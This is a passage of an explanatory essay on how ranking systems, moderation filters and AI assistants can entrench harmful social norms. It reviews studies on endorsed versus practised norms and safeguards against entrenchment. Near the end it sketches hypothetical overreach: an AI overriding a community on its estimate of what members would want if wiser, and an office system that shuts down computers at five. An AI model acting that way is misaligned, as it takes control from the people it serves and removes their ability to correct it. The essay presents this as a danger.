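| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes in the middle column are statistically reliable. Party loyalty and dislike of the other party did not change reliably. The ranked feed promoted conservative content and led people to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following those activists after the ranking was switched off. These lasting follows may also explain why Meta's users did not change when they lost their ranked feeds. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study, about a quarter of the sample, may have been easier to influence than those who had kept the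 default.

In this experiment, ranking first changed some opinions within weeks, then led people to follow accounts that kept supplying similar posts. That lasting effect matters most for norms, because people judge what is normal by the accounts they follow. Correcting the ranking would not automatically change whom they follow.

There is strong evidence that ranking can make a minority's conduct look common, but only indirect evidence that it entrenches harmful norms. No one has yet measured whether a community with a ranked feed takes longer to abandon a harmful norm. The small effects found in many experiments don't rule out entrenchment. As Milli and colleagues point out about the Meta study, changing some users' feeds does not change what everyone else has learned to post. Researchers testing for entrenchment would therefore have to assign whole communities to different feeds.

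## Following the norms people endorse instead of the norms they practise

A system that followed the norm the night-message team endorses instead of the one it practises would try to protect everyone's evenings. Researchers have proposed several versions of this idea, which differ mainly in what counts as endorsement.

Even when the endorsed norm is clear, acting on it can backfire. If an employee's email assistant stops replying at night because the employee hates having to reply then, the employee is penalised like anyone else who stops alone. To be useful, the assistant would have to help the team stop together, or at least show the employee that the others are ready to stop.

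### Five tests of endorsement

People can endorse a norm in at least five senses:

1. **Private approval.** Members approve of the norm when they answer anonymously.
2. **Approval on reflection.** They would approve of it if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think.
3. **Approval after discussion.** They approve of it once they have heard from one another.
4. **Acceptability to everyone affected.** Nobody who has to live with the norm has a reasonable objection to it.
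5. **A legitimate decision.** An institution with proper authority adopted the norm through a fair procedure.

In a hypothetical office of 100 people, the norm is to stay until the manager goes home, usually at about eight. Ninety people comply. The other ten collect children or look after relatives, so they leave at five and miss out on the good projects. All ten have temporary contracts, and nobody invites them to staff meetings. In private, 70 of the 100 reject the norm, including the ten carers. A system trained on door records and project lists would learn that people stay until eight and that those who leave earlier get worse work.

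In an anonymous poll, the norm fails by 70 to 30. But a poll doesn't measure how much a norm burdens each person. If only 40 people had rejected the norm, it would have passed by 60 to 40 and burdened the carers just as much.

Now suppose the staff learn that evening calls from overseas clients bring in a third of the firm's income. Thirty of the 70 opponents decide that the norm makes sense. Five of the 30 supporters learn how hard it is on the carers and turn against it. On reflection, the staff support the norm by 55 to 45. Other facts could have moved opinion the other way, so whoever selects the facts has a lot of influence.

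Discussion can produce options that no poll offered. At a staff meeting, somebody points out that ten people are enough to take the calls. The staff there agree on a rota in which everyone stays late one evening in ten, and most people are delighted, but the carers, who weren't at the meeting, can't stay late any evening.

The carers therefore have a strong objection to the rota. Their colleagues have only a weak objection to excusing them, because with 90 people on the rota each would stay one evening in nine. The norm that everyone could accept is probably a rota that excuses the carers, with nobody holding it against them. The test needs the word "reasonable" because without it one person who hates all rotas could block any agreement.

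Finally, suppose an elected staff council has the authority to set working hours, but temporary staff have no vote. The council adopts the rota for everyone. Its decision is public and takes effect on a known date, and voters can replace the council if they dislike the decision. The decision's legitimacy depends on whether it was fair to deny temporary staff a vote.

| What the system follows | Resulting norm | Who may lose out |
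|---|---|---|
| Current practice | Stay until the manager leaves | The 70 who reject the norm |
| Private approval | Leave when your work is done | Any minority that loses the poll |
| Approval on reflection | Stay until the manager leaves | People whose situation the chosen facts omit |
| Approval after discussion | A rota for everyone | People who weren't at the meeting |
| Acceptability to all | A rota that excuses the carers | Everyone, if an unreasonable veto blocks change |
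| Institutional decision | A rota for everyone | People without a vote |

A developer who promises to follow "what people really want" has therefore not yet said what the system will do.

### What Saudi husbands privately thought

In early 2018, only 4% of the young married men in a national Saudi survey had a wife who worked outside the home. A system that learned norms from employment records would probably have concluded that these men disapproved of wives working. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found in *Misperceived Social Norms* that most of them approved.

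The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three quarters guessed too low.

The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Every man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask whether their wives had looked for work.

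In a separate experiment, a survey company offered a one-day job to about 300 women who had shown interest in phoning people from home. The women could make the calls or interview people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. The company told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

| Outcome | Without the information | With the information |
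|---|---|---|
| Man signed his wife up for the app | 23% | 32% |
| Wife later applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife later had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |
| Woman chose the job in the malls | 18% | 33% |
| Woman turned up for the job in the malls | 15% | 26% |

The rise in sign-ups came from men who had guessed too low. The study was too small to show whether more wives ended up working, and the results for job applications and interviews rely on husbands' reports.

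The men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues used a list experiment in their national survey of about 1,500 men. Each man said how many statements on a list he agreed with, but not which ones, so no individual revealed his view. Only some of the men had the statement about women's work on their list; the other statements were the same for everyone. If the averages with and without it were, say, 2.8 and 2.0, the difference of 0.8 would mean that 80% agreed with the extra statement. Support was 80% by this method, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

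This is strong evidence that practice can be a poor guide to private opinion. It also shows that telling people about private opinion can change what they do. But the researchers told people what others thought and let them decide. Nobody tested a system that quietly acted on the endorsed norm, so the experiments support publicising hidden agreement more than building such a system.

Private approval in the main experiment also meant the approval of husbands, although the norm restricted women. Husbands' views mattered in practice because, under the custom of male guardianship, they commonly have the final word on whether their wives work.

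The wording of a question matters too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, the abstract of a seminar talk, reports that male and female students in a later survey in Riyadh also underestimated support for women's employment, but that the patterns were markedly different for questions about how it affects family life. A system given only the answers to the general question could easily misjudge what people think about mothers of young children.

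### Asking which values are wiser

Polls record people's existing opinions. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to capture something closer to what people would approve of on reflection. Their method produces a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a given situation.

1. **Interview.** A chatbot asks a participant how an AI should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the participant replies with a slogan, the chatbot asks about choices they have made and what they paid attention to. It then summarises the underlying value on a card, which the participant can edit.
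2. **Comparison.** The participant reads short stories in which somebody moves from one value to another, and judges whether that person became wiser.
3. **Graph.** If a majority says yes, an arrow runs from the old value to the wiser one for that kind of situation.
4. **Ranking.** An algorithm designed for ranking web pages scores the values. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, then D also gets some credit for A's win over B.

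A trial with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics, produced a graph of 85 values and 100 arrows. Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes. When participants saw their own value's place in the graph, 89% thought it was fair.

The ranking might help a small group with relevant experience. In the 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". This value rose in the ranking as the researchers added more people's judgements, but fell slightly in a simple vote count. One value on one question is weak evidence, but the result suggests how the ten carers might persuade an office of 100. Colleagues who don't share the carers' situation would only need to recognise that the carers had understood something about it.

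One weakness of the method is that GPT-4 wrote the stories used in the second step and was told to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story could sway participants and that they don't know by how much. They also had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the fairness ratings cover only the graph and not an AI's behaviour.

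A bigger limitation for harmful norms is that some conflicts are about power. Klingefjord and colleagues say that their method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side can win only if the other loses, and suggest voting or separate models for these. The method may therefore work better for inefficient norms than for unjust ones. For example, a manager who gets three unpaid hours a day from 90 people could sincerely agree that valuing family time is wise and still want them to stay late.

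### Standards for an AI's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people they affect, rather than aim to satisfy the preferences of one user or the combined preferences of everyone. Preferences would still be useful as evidence.

They think developers already do part of this without describing it that way. When people rate a chatbot's answers during training, they mostly judge whether each answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. These are judgements about how a good assistant behaves, and a rater can make them about an answer they have no personal use for.

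In the office, an email assistant and a program that allocates projects would have different standards. The assistant works for one person and could help them leave at five, as long as this didn't harm others. The allocation program has power over all 100 people, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would want the firm to be able to justify the program's standards to each of them, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The firm couldn't justify giving the carers worse projects just because most of the staff didn't mind.

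They are wary of majority judgements for a similar reason. If most of the people who rate content don't notice that an image demeans a minority, a system trained on their average rating will cause harm. One remedy is to choose raters from the people most directly affected. Another, for serious disagreements, is to give all the weight to the person with the strongest objection. In the office, that person would probably be a carer. But people who know that the strongest objection wins have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

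*Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up role standards and adds that communities with different ideas of the good life should have real authorship of the models that serve them. This condition is hard to meet because a negotiation over an AI's role can leave out the same people as a staff meeting.

Negotiations can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that if a system hardly affects anyone else, each side can run its own. They suggest that in other cases an AI could follow the norms that people would agree on.

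### Simulating an agreement

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, explain how an AI might work out such a hypothetical agreement. Contractualism, roughly, is the view that people should live by terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. To compare possible agreements, Levine and colleagues suggest multiplying everyone's gains:

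benefit of arrangement *x* = Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Here Δ*u*₁(*x*) is how much better off the first person is under *x* than if nobody cooperated, and so on for all *n* people.

The norm that women take the minutes at meetings illustrates the formula. Suppose a man and a woman each gain 5 from having minutes, and whoever takes all of them loses 4 in time and effort.

| Arrangement | His gain | Her gain | Sum | Product |
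|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes all the minutes | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| They take turns | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The sum is the same either way, but the product is higher for taking turns because the split is even. However, this result depends on comparing both arrangements with a workplace where nobody takes minutes. If the AI started from current practice instead, taking turns would leave the man 2 worse off, so no deal would benefit both people and the AI would conclude that the existing norm should stay. Levine and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from what people would do if they didn't cooperate, but in a real workplace that is often hard to say.

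Working out an ideal agreement for every decision would take far too long. Levine and colleagues therefore want the AI to choose among several methods, such as following an ordinary rule, imagining that everybody acted the same way, simulating a negotiation, or asking the people concerned. It should pick the method whose expected benefit most exceeds the time and effort required. A familiar, low-stakes case might call only for a rule, while an unfamiliar and important one might justify a real meeting of the people concerned.

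They tested part of this on 240 situations that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file without permission when nobody can reach them. In half of the situations, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person whom the rule protects. Models told to rely on rules often got these wrong. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the longest answers. Models that first chose a method were usually right, and their answers were in between in length.

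An answer counted as "right" if it matched the one the researchers had worked out using contractualist reasoning. The experiment shows that models can carry out this method when told to, but it does not show that the real people would have agreed.

The approach seems well suited to exceptions to good rules. Levine and colleagues give the example of a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where all the affected neighbours are invited to a New Year's Eve party and have consented to it. An AI that understood the purpose of the ban would have no reason to enforce it that night. Changing a harmful norm is harder, because the model has to represent the people it harms. If the model learned about the office from meeting notes, it would have very little information about what the carers want, and its simulated carers might agree to the rota.

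### Leaving the decision to institutions

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell propose an approach that relies less on an AI's own judgement. They suggest creating "Model Specification Institutions", in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would decide what behaviour is acceptable from AI agents. These institutions would publish a written standard and training examples. They would also run a service that agents could consult during a task. The service would pass hard questions to a human jury or predict what the jury would decide.

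Democratic procedures, rather than AI developers, would determine who serves as a member, much as laws govern the selection of judges and jurors. In one of the essay's examples, a local official presses a retailer's purchasing agent to drop a supplier who opposed the official's re-election. A trade association could set up an institution whose standard requires the agents of the association's members to ignore such pressure.

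When a harmful norm has a tipping point, a shared standard has an advantage over private polls because it can help everyone switch at once. Suppose the staff council rules that only people on the rota need to stay after five. If every assistant and scheduling program in the office consults that ruling, they can all switch on the same day, and no employee has to be the first to leave on time.

The essay also distinguishes normative competence, which is skill at predicting and avoiding sanctions, from normative compliance, which is keeping to the community's rules even when the agent could break them unnoticed. It proposes measuring compliance by "sanction regret", which is how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would if it followed the rules fully.

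Under the office's current norm, a perfectly compliant agent would never let its owner leave before the manager, even when nobody was watching. The essay leaves some room for dissent, since the skills it proposes for agents include telling deliberate challenges to a norm apart from unintended misbehaviour. But it is a research agenda and doesn't settle who would set up these institutions in a workplace or forum whose leaders benefit from the existing norm.

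### The case for fitting in locally

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing … quilt*, doubt that there is a single set of endorsed norms to find. They reject what they call the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that reasonable people with enough time and information would agree on one ethics. They point out that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. People also find it hard to tell their important rules from their merely customary ones, because breaking either kind brings similar punishment. Someone who claims to know what everybody would want on reflection may therefore be describing the ideals of one culture, and may treat people who don't share them as mistaken.

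Leibo and colleagues would rather have AI systems fit the setting they work in. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant that helps write comedy, for example, but not from one that provides technical support. Communities would adapt systems to their own norms, and the systems would keep learning from approval and disapproval. Users, developers, platforms and regulators would share authority.

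Such a system could easily reinforce bad norms. In the office, it would learn from the colleagues who frown at people for leaving early, because the frowns are the feedback available. The 70 people who privately reject the norm would have no effect on what it learns unless they said something.

Leibo and colleagues reply that their view is pragmatic, not relativist. Norms differ, but every society needs ways of handling conflict over them, such as courts, legislatures and negotiation, and people can study and improve these methods. Communities would also have to respect the constraints of the wider society. On this view, norms change because groups with different interests argue, bargain and compromise, not because everybody comes to see the same truth. Change can also come from outside a community. One of their examples is desegregation, which the American government enforced after the Supreme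 Court's decision in *Brown v. Board of Education*, whether people liked it or not.

That is a good answer when the people whom a norm harms can start a dispute and get it heard. The carers can't easily do either, since anyone who complains may not get another contract, so the office looks peaceful to an outsider. Leibo and colleagues mainly want to prevent conflicts that destabilise society, which gives an AI little reason to question a norm that survives because the people it harms keep quiet. They also observe that a society can function while many of its members only act as if they agree with its rules. This is often good in a divided country, but it is also what happens in pluralistic ignorance.

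Their doubts about convergence are a serious problem for two tests of endorsement, approval on reflection and simulated agreements, because nobody can check the answer. The doubts hardly affect private approval. In Riyadh, the researchers didn't have to assume that reasonable men would eventually agree about women's work, because they asked men in private and 87% already agreed.

### When endorsement is a poor guide

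Relying on private approval does not protect against a harmful norm that people sincerely support. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in the office believed that carers should not lead projects. Most people would endorse the norm in an anonymous poll, and might well still endorse it after reflection and discussion. It would fail the test that a norm must be acceptable to everyone affected, because the carers have a reasonable objection. A staff council might still adopt it, unless a fairness rule from outside the firm prevented that.

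The carers might even come to agree with the norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on the philosophers Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, note that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, including under oppression. Someone who has never had a chance to lead a project may stop wanting to. More information may not help, since they may already know all the facts. An AI that accepts the preference helps to preserve the norm, but ignoring it would treat an adult as unable to speak for themselves. A partial solution is to change the options before asking. The firm could let carers lead projects for six months and then ask what they prefer, although the trial would also influence their answer.

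The result of any test also depends on who takes part. If the original poll had included the firm's 60 overseas clients, and they had all liked being able to call in the evening, the norm would have passed by 90 to 70. Office hours clearly affect clients, but they also affect the carers' children, and nobody would think of polling them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues end their argument for collectively endorsed standards by warning that "we had better make sure that a 'we' exists to endorse them".

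People may also answer insincerely, and the checks that worked in Saudi Arabia won't work everywhere. A list experiment needs a large sample, so it would be useless on a team of ten. It also measures only overall support, so a personal assistant couldn't use it to learn what its own user thinks. The Saudi men had little to gain by lying, because their answers didn't set any rule. If a system turned poll results into office policy, people who get ahead by staying late would have a reason to overstate how much they value it.

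The greatest danger may be an AI that overrides a community in the name of what its members would want if they were wiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", would have an AI act on what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. A defender can reply that such an AI would act only where people's wishes agreed, but somebody would still have to build the system that estimates those wishes, and nobody could check its estimates by asking the wiser people, because they don't exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly expect that a single powerful AI trying to satisfy all of humanity's preferences would lead to "a tyranny of creator values".

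The harm from a wrong estimate depends on what the AI does with it. Suppose the office's system concludes that, on reflection, the staff would want everyone to leave by five. If it reports this and is wrong, people can say so, and someone will probably mention the overseas clients. If it shuts down the computers at five, the firm loses its evening calls, and anyone who finds a way to keep working is breaking a rule. After a few months, the door records would show almost everyone leaving at five, and a system that learned from them would treat this as the office's norm, although nobody there had chosen it.

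## Other safeguards against entrenchment

A system that begins by following the right norm can still entrench it after circumstances change. Other safeguards address particular failures, such as out-of-date records, missing data, rules that nobody can read, false beliefs about other people, and norms that burden a minority. Researchers have tested only some of these safeguards, and the case for random release, expiry dates, minimum rights and freedom to leave rests mostly on argument.

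### Assistants that weaken their own pull

The simplest remedy for an out-of-date model is to update it faster. In the earlier example, where 70% of a community abandon a norm on the same day, abandoning it remains disadvantageous until the machine's tenth update. If each update closed half the gap between the machine's record and current practice, instead of a tenth, abandoning the norm would become advantageous after two updates. In simulations of a sudden change, Tomašev and colleagues found that recovery became much slower when the assistant's pull, *α*, was above about 0.25 and its update rate, *λ*, was below 0.1, and that faster updates removed much of the delay.

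They warn that rapid updates could also make a system swing back and forth. A forum filter that moves halfway toward the newest data at every update might treat a weekend of spam as a change in the forum's norms. Faster retraining also can't help if the new data contain only the filter's own decisions.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "adaptive alignment", in which the assistant pulls less strongly on users who have fallen behind:

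change in *α* = −*ηα*‖*V* − *E*‖² + *ρ*(*α*₀ − *α*)

Here ‖*V* − *E*‖ is the distance between the user's values and the values that would serve the user best. The pull weakens at a rate set by *η* and returns to its normal strength, *α*₀, at a rate set by *ρ*. If the distance stays at *d*, the pull settles at *α*₀*ρ*/(*ρ* + *ηd*²). The table uses *α*₀ = 0.8 and invented rates of *ρ* = 0.1 and *η* = 1.

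| Distance between the user and the environment | Assistant's pull |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.07 |

In one simulation of a sudden change, a fixed pull of 0.8 held the user close to outdated values, while the adaptive pull dropped and let the user catch up. In a second simulation, if the assistant still updated its record slowly, the record stayed near the old values, and the returning pull drew the user part of the way back to them. Raising the update rate whenever the user fell behind largely prevented this.

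Both mechanisms depend on *E*, which the simulation supplies but a real assistant would have to estimate. Tomašev and colleagues concede that developers would need substitute signals, and the obvious ones are poor:

- **The gap between the record and the user.** This can stay small while both are far behind the environment.
- **Complaints.** An assistant that flatters its users may hide the very mismatch they would complain about.
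- **What other people do.** On the night-message team, this measure would classify the one person who had stopped answering as the person out of step.

If a community is becoming crueller, an assistant that treats the community's latest behaviour as its target will stop supporting its user's kinder values when they are most useful. The developer could choose the target instead, but would then be deciding which social changes count as progress.

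### Letting some violations through

On the forum that bans salary posts, the filter removes every such post, so nobody can tell that the share of members who object to them has fallen from 80% to 20%. The forum could instead publish a random 1% of the posts the filter would have removed, and privately ask randomly chosen members whether each one should have stayed up. If 20 of 100 answers are objections, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, small enough to rule out 80%.

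If the filter publishes 10 of the 1,000 posts it catches, and the developers label the other 990 as violations, the answers about those 10 will hardly affect the next version. Because the filter chose the 10 at random, the developers can instead drop the 990 and count each published post 100 times.

The closest evidence comes from an audit that did not involve releasing blocked posts. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) reviewed Bluesky posts by hand. They judged that 83.7% of 1,000 posts labelled by Bluesky's moderation service were unsafe, as were 34.6% of 1,000 similar posts it had not labelled. Small samples were therefore enough to reveal both wrongly labelled posts and missed ones. Because the reviewers applied Bluesky's own categories, this kind of audit can show that a filter misapplies a rule, but not that members have stopped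 caring about the rule.

A platform would do better to choose whole types of low-risk content and release some posts at every level of filter confidence, while never releasing threats or people's home addresses. Releasing only borderline posts, which the filter classifies with low confidence, might seem more cautious, but it tests a norm less the better established that norm is. It would miss the salary posts, for example, because after years of removals the filter classifies them with high confidence.

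Public reactions to the released posts could also mislead. Members who don't mind a salary post may still scold its author to look loyal, as the students in the wine-tasting experiment did. The forum therefore needs to collect answers privately and protect the author from penalties.

### Rules that members can read and change

Filters trained on past removals have no readable rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two freely downloadable models that judge a post against a written policy supplied by the developer and give their reasoning. If a forum changes "no salary posts" to "salary posts on Fridays only", the models can apply the new rule at once, without retraining.

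This flexibility has drawbacks. According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and reasoning about every post takes a lot of computing power. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model was 46.3% accurate on OpenAI's own test, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. The test was strict, since an answer counted only if the model judged the content correctly under several policies at once.

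Majumdar and colleagues tested the approach on 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Gemini 3.5 had an F1 score of 0.60 when it worked from the full written policy, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's existing system. Gemini found about two thirds of the unsafe posts, but 45% of the posts it flagged were harmless. These figures are rough because only 27 of the posts were unsafe. When Gemini worked from examples of past decisions instead, it scored 0.59 and cost about three times as much to run. So a platform may be able to stop relying on past decisions, and the mistakes in them, without losing accuracy.

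The policy has to be detailed. The models flagged roughly twice as many posts when given only the categories' names and short descriptions as when they also had instructions for applying the categories. A small forum with one-line rules could therefore get much stricter enforcement than its members intended.

Publishing a policy also doesn't guarantee that it is the one enforced. Bluesky does not disclose the rules its human moderators use, so Majumdar and colleagues instead used the rules of Hive, whose software automates some of the labels. They supplied 177 rules to the model Gemma 4, which never cited about half of them when explaining its decisions on the labelled posts. Some of the uncited rules may not have been relevant, but members who amended a relevant one might find that nothing changed.

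Models also interpret the same written rules differently. Gemma 4 labelled some posts rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen 3.5 often labelled the same posts safe and cited the exceptions. Switching models can therefore change a platform's rules in practice, even if the written rules stay the same.

In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) add that a community's instructions rank below those of the company that built the model. Moderators may also keep the instructions secret to make evasion harder. If volunteers stop applying the rules themselves, they may lose the knowledge they need to revise them, and communities may start wording rules to suit the software. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators and that people should be able to appeal.

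Appeals provide evidence that enforcement is too strict, which platforms otherwise rarely get. But reviewers usually consider only whether the rule was applied correctly, so a colleague who was flagged for replying late, and did reply late, would probably lose an appeal even if the norm is harmful. For appeals to help with a harmful norm, members must be able to challenge the rule itself. A forum could, for example, hold a vote on any rule if moderators reverse more than a fifth of the appealed removals under it. Many people don't appeal when they expect to lose or get no answer, so a low number of appeals would not prove that members are content.

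An expiry date makes a rule lapse unless members renew it, so its supporters, rather than its opponents, have to organise. It also gives everyone the same date to change their behaviour. However, only the AI system's sanction expires, and colleagues can still disapprove of anyone who breaks the rule. Members may also renew every rule out of habit, especially if those who disliked the rules have already left, or they may let a good rule against harassment lapse because nobody came to the vote.

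### Correcting beliefs about other people

If people keep a norm because they misjudge each other's opinions, publishing those opinions can help, as it did with husbands in Riyadh. But on a team of ten, a manager who sees a unanimous result knows how each person voted, so for small groups it might be better to publish only whether most people support the rule.

A team that already knows everyone hates the rule needs more than a poll. Its members could make conditional promises, such as "I will stop following the rule if at least four others do", and a program could keep the promises secret until enough people had made them. Everyone who had promised would then stop on the same evening.

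Accurate information doesn't always favour the better norm. If most people sincerely support a harmful rule, publishing their support strengthens it. The truth can also undermine a useful rule. In the dog-owner example, an owner loses 2 points by cleaning up and expects to lose 3 from other people's disapproval by not doing so. If a survey reveals that the disapproval would take away only 1.5 points, the first owner to stop cleaning up gains half a point. Other owners soon stop too, and the park becomes filthy.

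Another approach, bridging-based ranking, changes which posts people see by favouring those that appeal to groups that usually disagree. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 4% of Republicans like one post, while 25% of each party like another. The first post ranks higher by average support across the two parties (32% against 25%), but the second ranks higher if each post is scored by its support from the party that likes it less (25% against 4%).

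*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of this kind. For up to six months around the 2024 American election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either left their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds unchanged or applied one of five new rankings. The ranking closest to the example above, "Diverse Approval", replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable and interesting.

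| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hostility between parties, all five rankings combined | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Hostility, Diverse Approval alone | Not statistically reliable |
| Hostility, favouring constructive posts and demoting toxic ones | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Hostility, adding news from varied sources | −0.044 standard deviations |
| Beliefs about others' support for partisan violence | No effect found |

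The combined effect was small, equal to 1.5 degrees on a 100-point scale of how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform changed everybody's feed, because the extension didn't work on phones and writers had no reason to change what they posted. But the rankings made no detectable difference to what people think others approve of, which is the outcome most relevant to norms (last row of the table).

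Bridging could even protect a harmful norm that both sides accept. In the office where people stay until the manager leaves, suppose the sales and engineering departments disagree about almost everything but agree that carers should stay late too. Neither department would like a carer's complaint about this, so a bridging feed would rank it near the bottom.

### Protecting the people a norm burdens

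Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025), in *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, design agents to consider such people directly. The agents apply the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

The agents gather berries on a grid, lose health over time and regain it by eating. They can also throw berries to one another. In one environment, short agents see only berries on the ground and tall agents see only those in trees. In the other, each agent has its own garden plot, and some plots grow more berries than others.

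After each action, a fairness module compares the well-being of the worst-off agent before and after. The acting agent gains 0.4 if it raises that agent's well-being, and loses 0.4 if it lowers it or passes up a chance to raise it. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers reduced the rewards that agents with the module received for finding and eating berries. A behaviour counted as a norm once 90% of the agents had adopted it. Agents with the module more often developed norms such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly.

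The researchers ran each society of four agents 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps. These are the averages for the garden plots, with well-being calculated from an agent's health and the berries it carried:

| Measure | Ordinary agents | Agents with the fairness module |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Well-being of the worst-off agent | 7.18 | 10.82 |
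| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Steps survived | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The difference in the fewest berries eaten was not statistically reliable, and the gain in survival was negligible. The other gains were clear, and protecting the worst-off agent did not reduce the total. The ordinary agents were not purely selfish, since both kinds of agent received the same reward for throwing berries.

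Woodgate and colleagues let every agent observe exactly how well the others were doing. In the office, that would mean knowing how much late evenings hurt each carer, which door records and staff meetings don't show. The agents also began without any norms, so the experiment shows that fair norms can form but not that they can replace an unfair one.

The maximin rule would protect the night-message norm if it were applied to one action at a time. Everybody on the team scores 0 while they all answer. The first person to stop falls to −2, which lowers the minimum, so an agent with this module would be penalised for stopping. The rule favours change only if the agent can compare the current arrangement with one in which everybody stops and scores 3. Fairness constraints are therefore a better safeguard against unjust norms than against inefficient ones.

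### Letting an agent choose the norms

A more ambitious idea is to have an AI select the norms for a whole population. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, a work-in-progress paper by Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos for a 2026 workshop, describes a simulation of 100 players who repeatedly met in pairs. One player could give up 1 point so that the other gained 10, or refuse. Some players always helped, some never did, and some helped only those with a good reputation. Players tended to copy whoever was earning more points.

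The AI decided how players earned their reputations. Each norm specified whether a player looked good or bad after each of four actions: helping a good person, refusing a good person, helping a bad person and refusing a bad person. This made 16 norms possible. At each step the AI saw a sample of encounters, but not which type each player was. It then picked a norm, and its reward was the amount of cooperation that followed.

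More observations generally led to more cooperation, though not steadily. When the AI saw one encounter at a time, it produced about as much cooperation as choosing norms at random. Even with many observations, it produced less than keeping one good norm throughout. This suggests that frequent changes reduce cooperation when a good norm is already in place. It doesn't show that stability is better in general, because the researchers picked fixed norms that earlier work had shown to support cooperation.

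The bigger risk of harmful norms comes from the AI's goal. Pires and colleagues rewarded their AI for cooperation, which makes the group richer in their game. If an employer rewarded a similar system for prompt replies, it would look for the norm that got employees to reply most promptly, even at eleven at night.

### Minimum rights and the freedom to leave

Minimum rights would set limits that no learned norm could override. A platform might guarantee that people receive a reason for every penalty, or that no filter treats one dialect as ruder than another. The most useful right for preventing entrenchment is probably the right to criticise the rules and the people who enforce them, because members need it to change any other norm. That right would have ruled out the Reddit classifiers that flagged every harmless mention of moderators.

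Rights work because they are hard to change, so a badly chosen one entrenches a mistake. A long list of rights can also make communities more alike. In the model of Tomašev and colleagues, fixed values set by a developer draw every group towards the same point. This is a reason to keep the list short and focused on how communities treat people, and to leave manners and customs to each community.

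People who dislike a community's norms can also leave. Platforms can make this easier by letting them keep their contacts, posts and reputation. If a new forum allows salary posts and thrives, members of the old one can see that allowing them works. The threat of departures may also make moderators listen to objections.

But when people leave, a community can lose the dissenters it needs for reform, and the option to leave doesn't help an employee who can't afford to resign. Moving also achieves little if the old and new forums use the same model with the same hidden tendencies. Easy exit helps people escape good norms too. For example, members banned for harassment can take their followers to a forum that permits it.

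### Ten colleagues and ten nurses

The safeguards are easiest to compare using the example of the night-message team. As before, a free evening is worth 3 and colleagues' disapproval of a lone leaver is worth 5. Suppose the employer has also installed software that imposes a fixed sanction of 3. Suppose also that the team has never discussed the rule, and that an anonymous poll would show the real disapproval is worth only 1.

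| Safeguard | How many must stop before the next person at least breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | No number is enough |
| Poll only | No number is enough |
| Software that tracks current practice | Seven |
| Software rule expires | Four |
| Tracking software and a poll | Three |
| Software rule expires and a poll | None |

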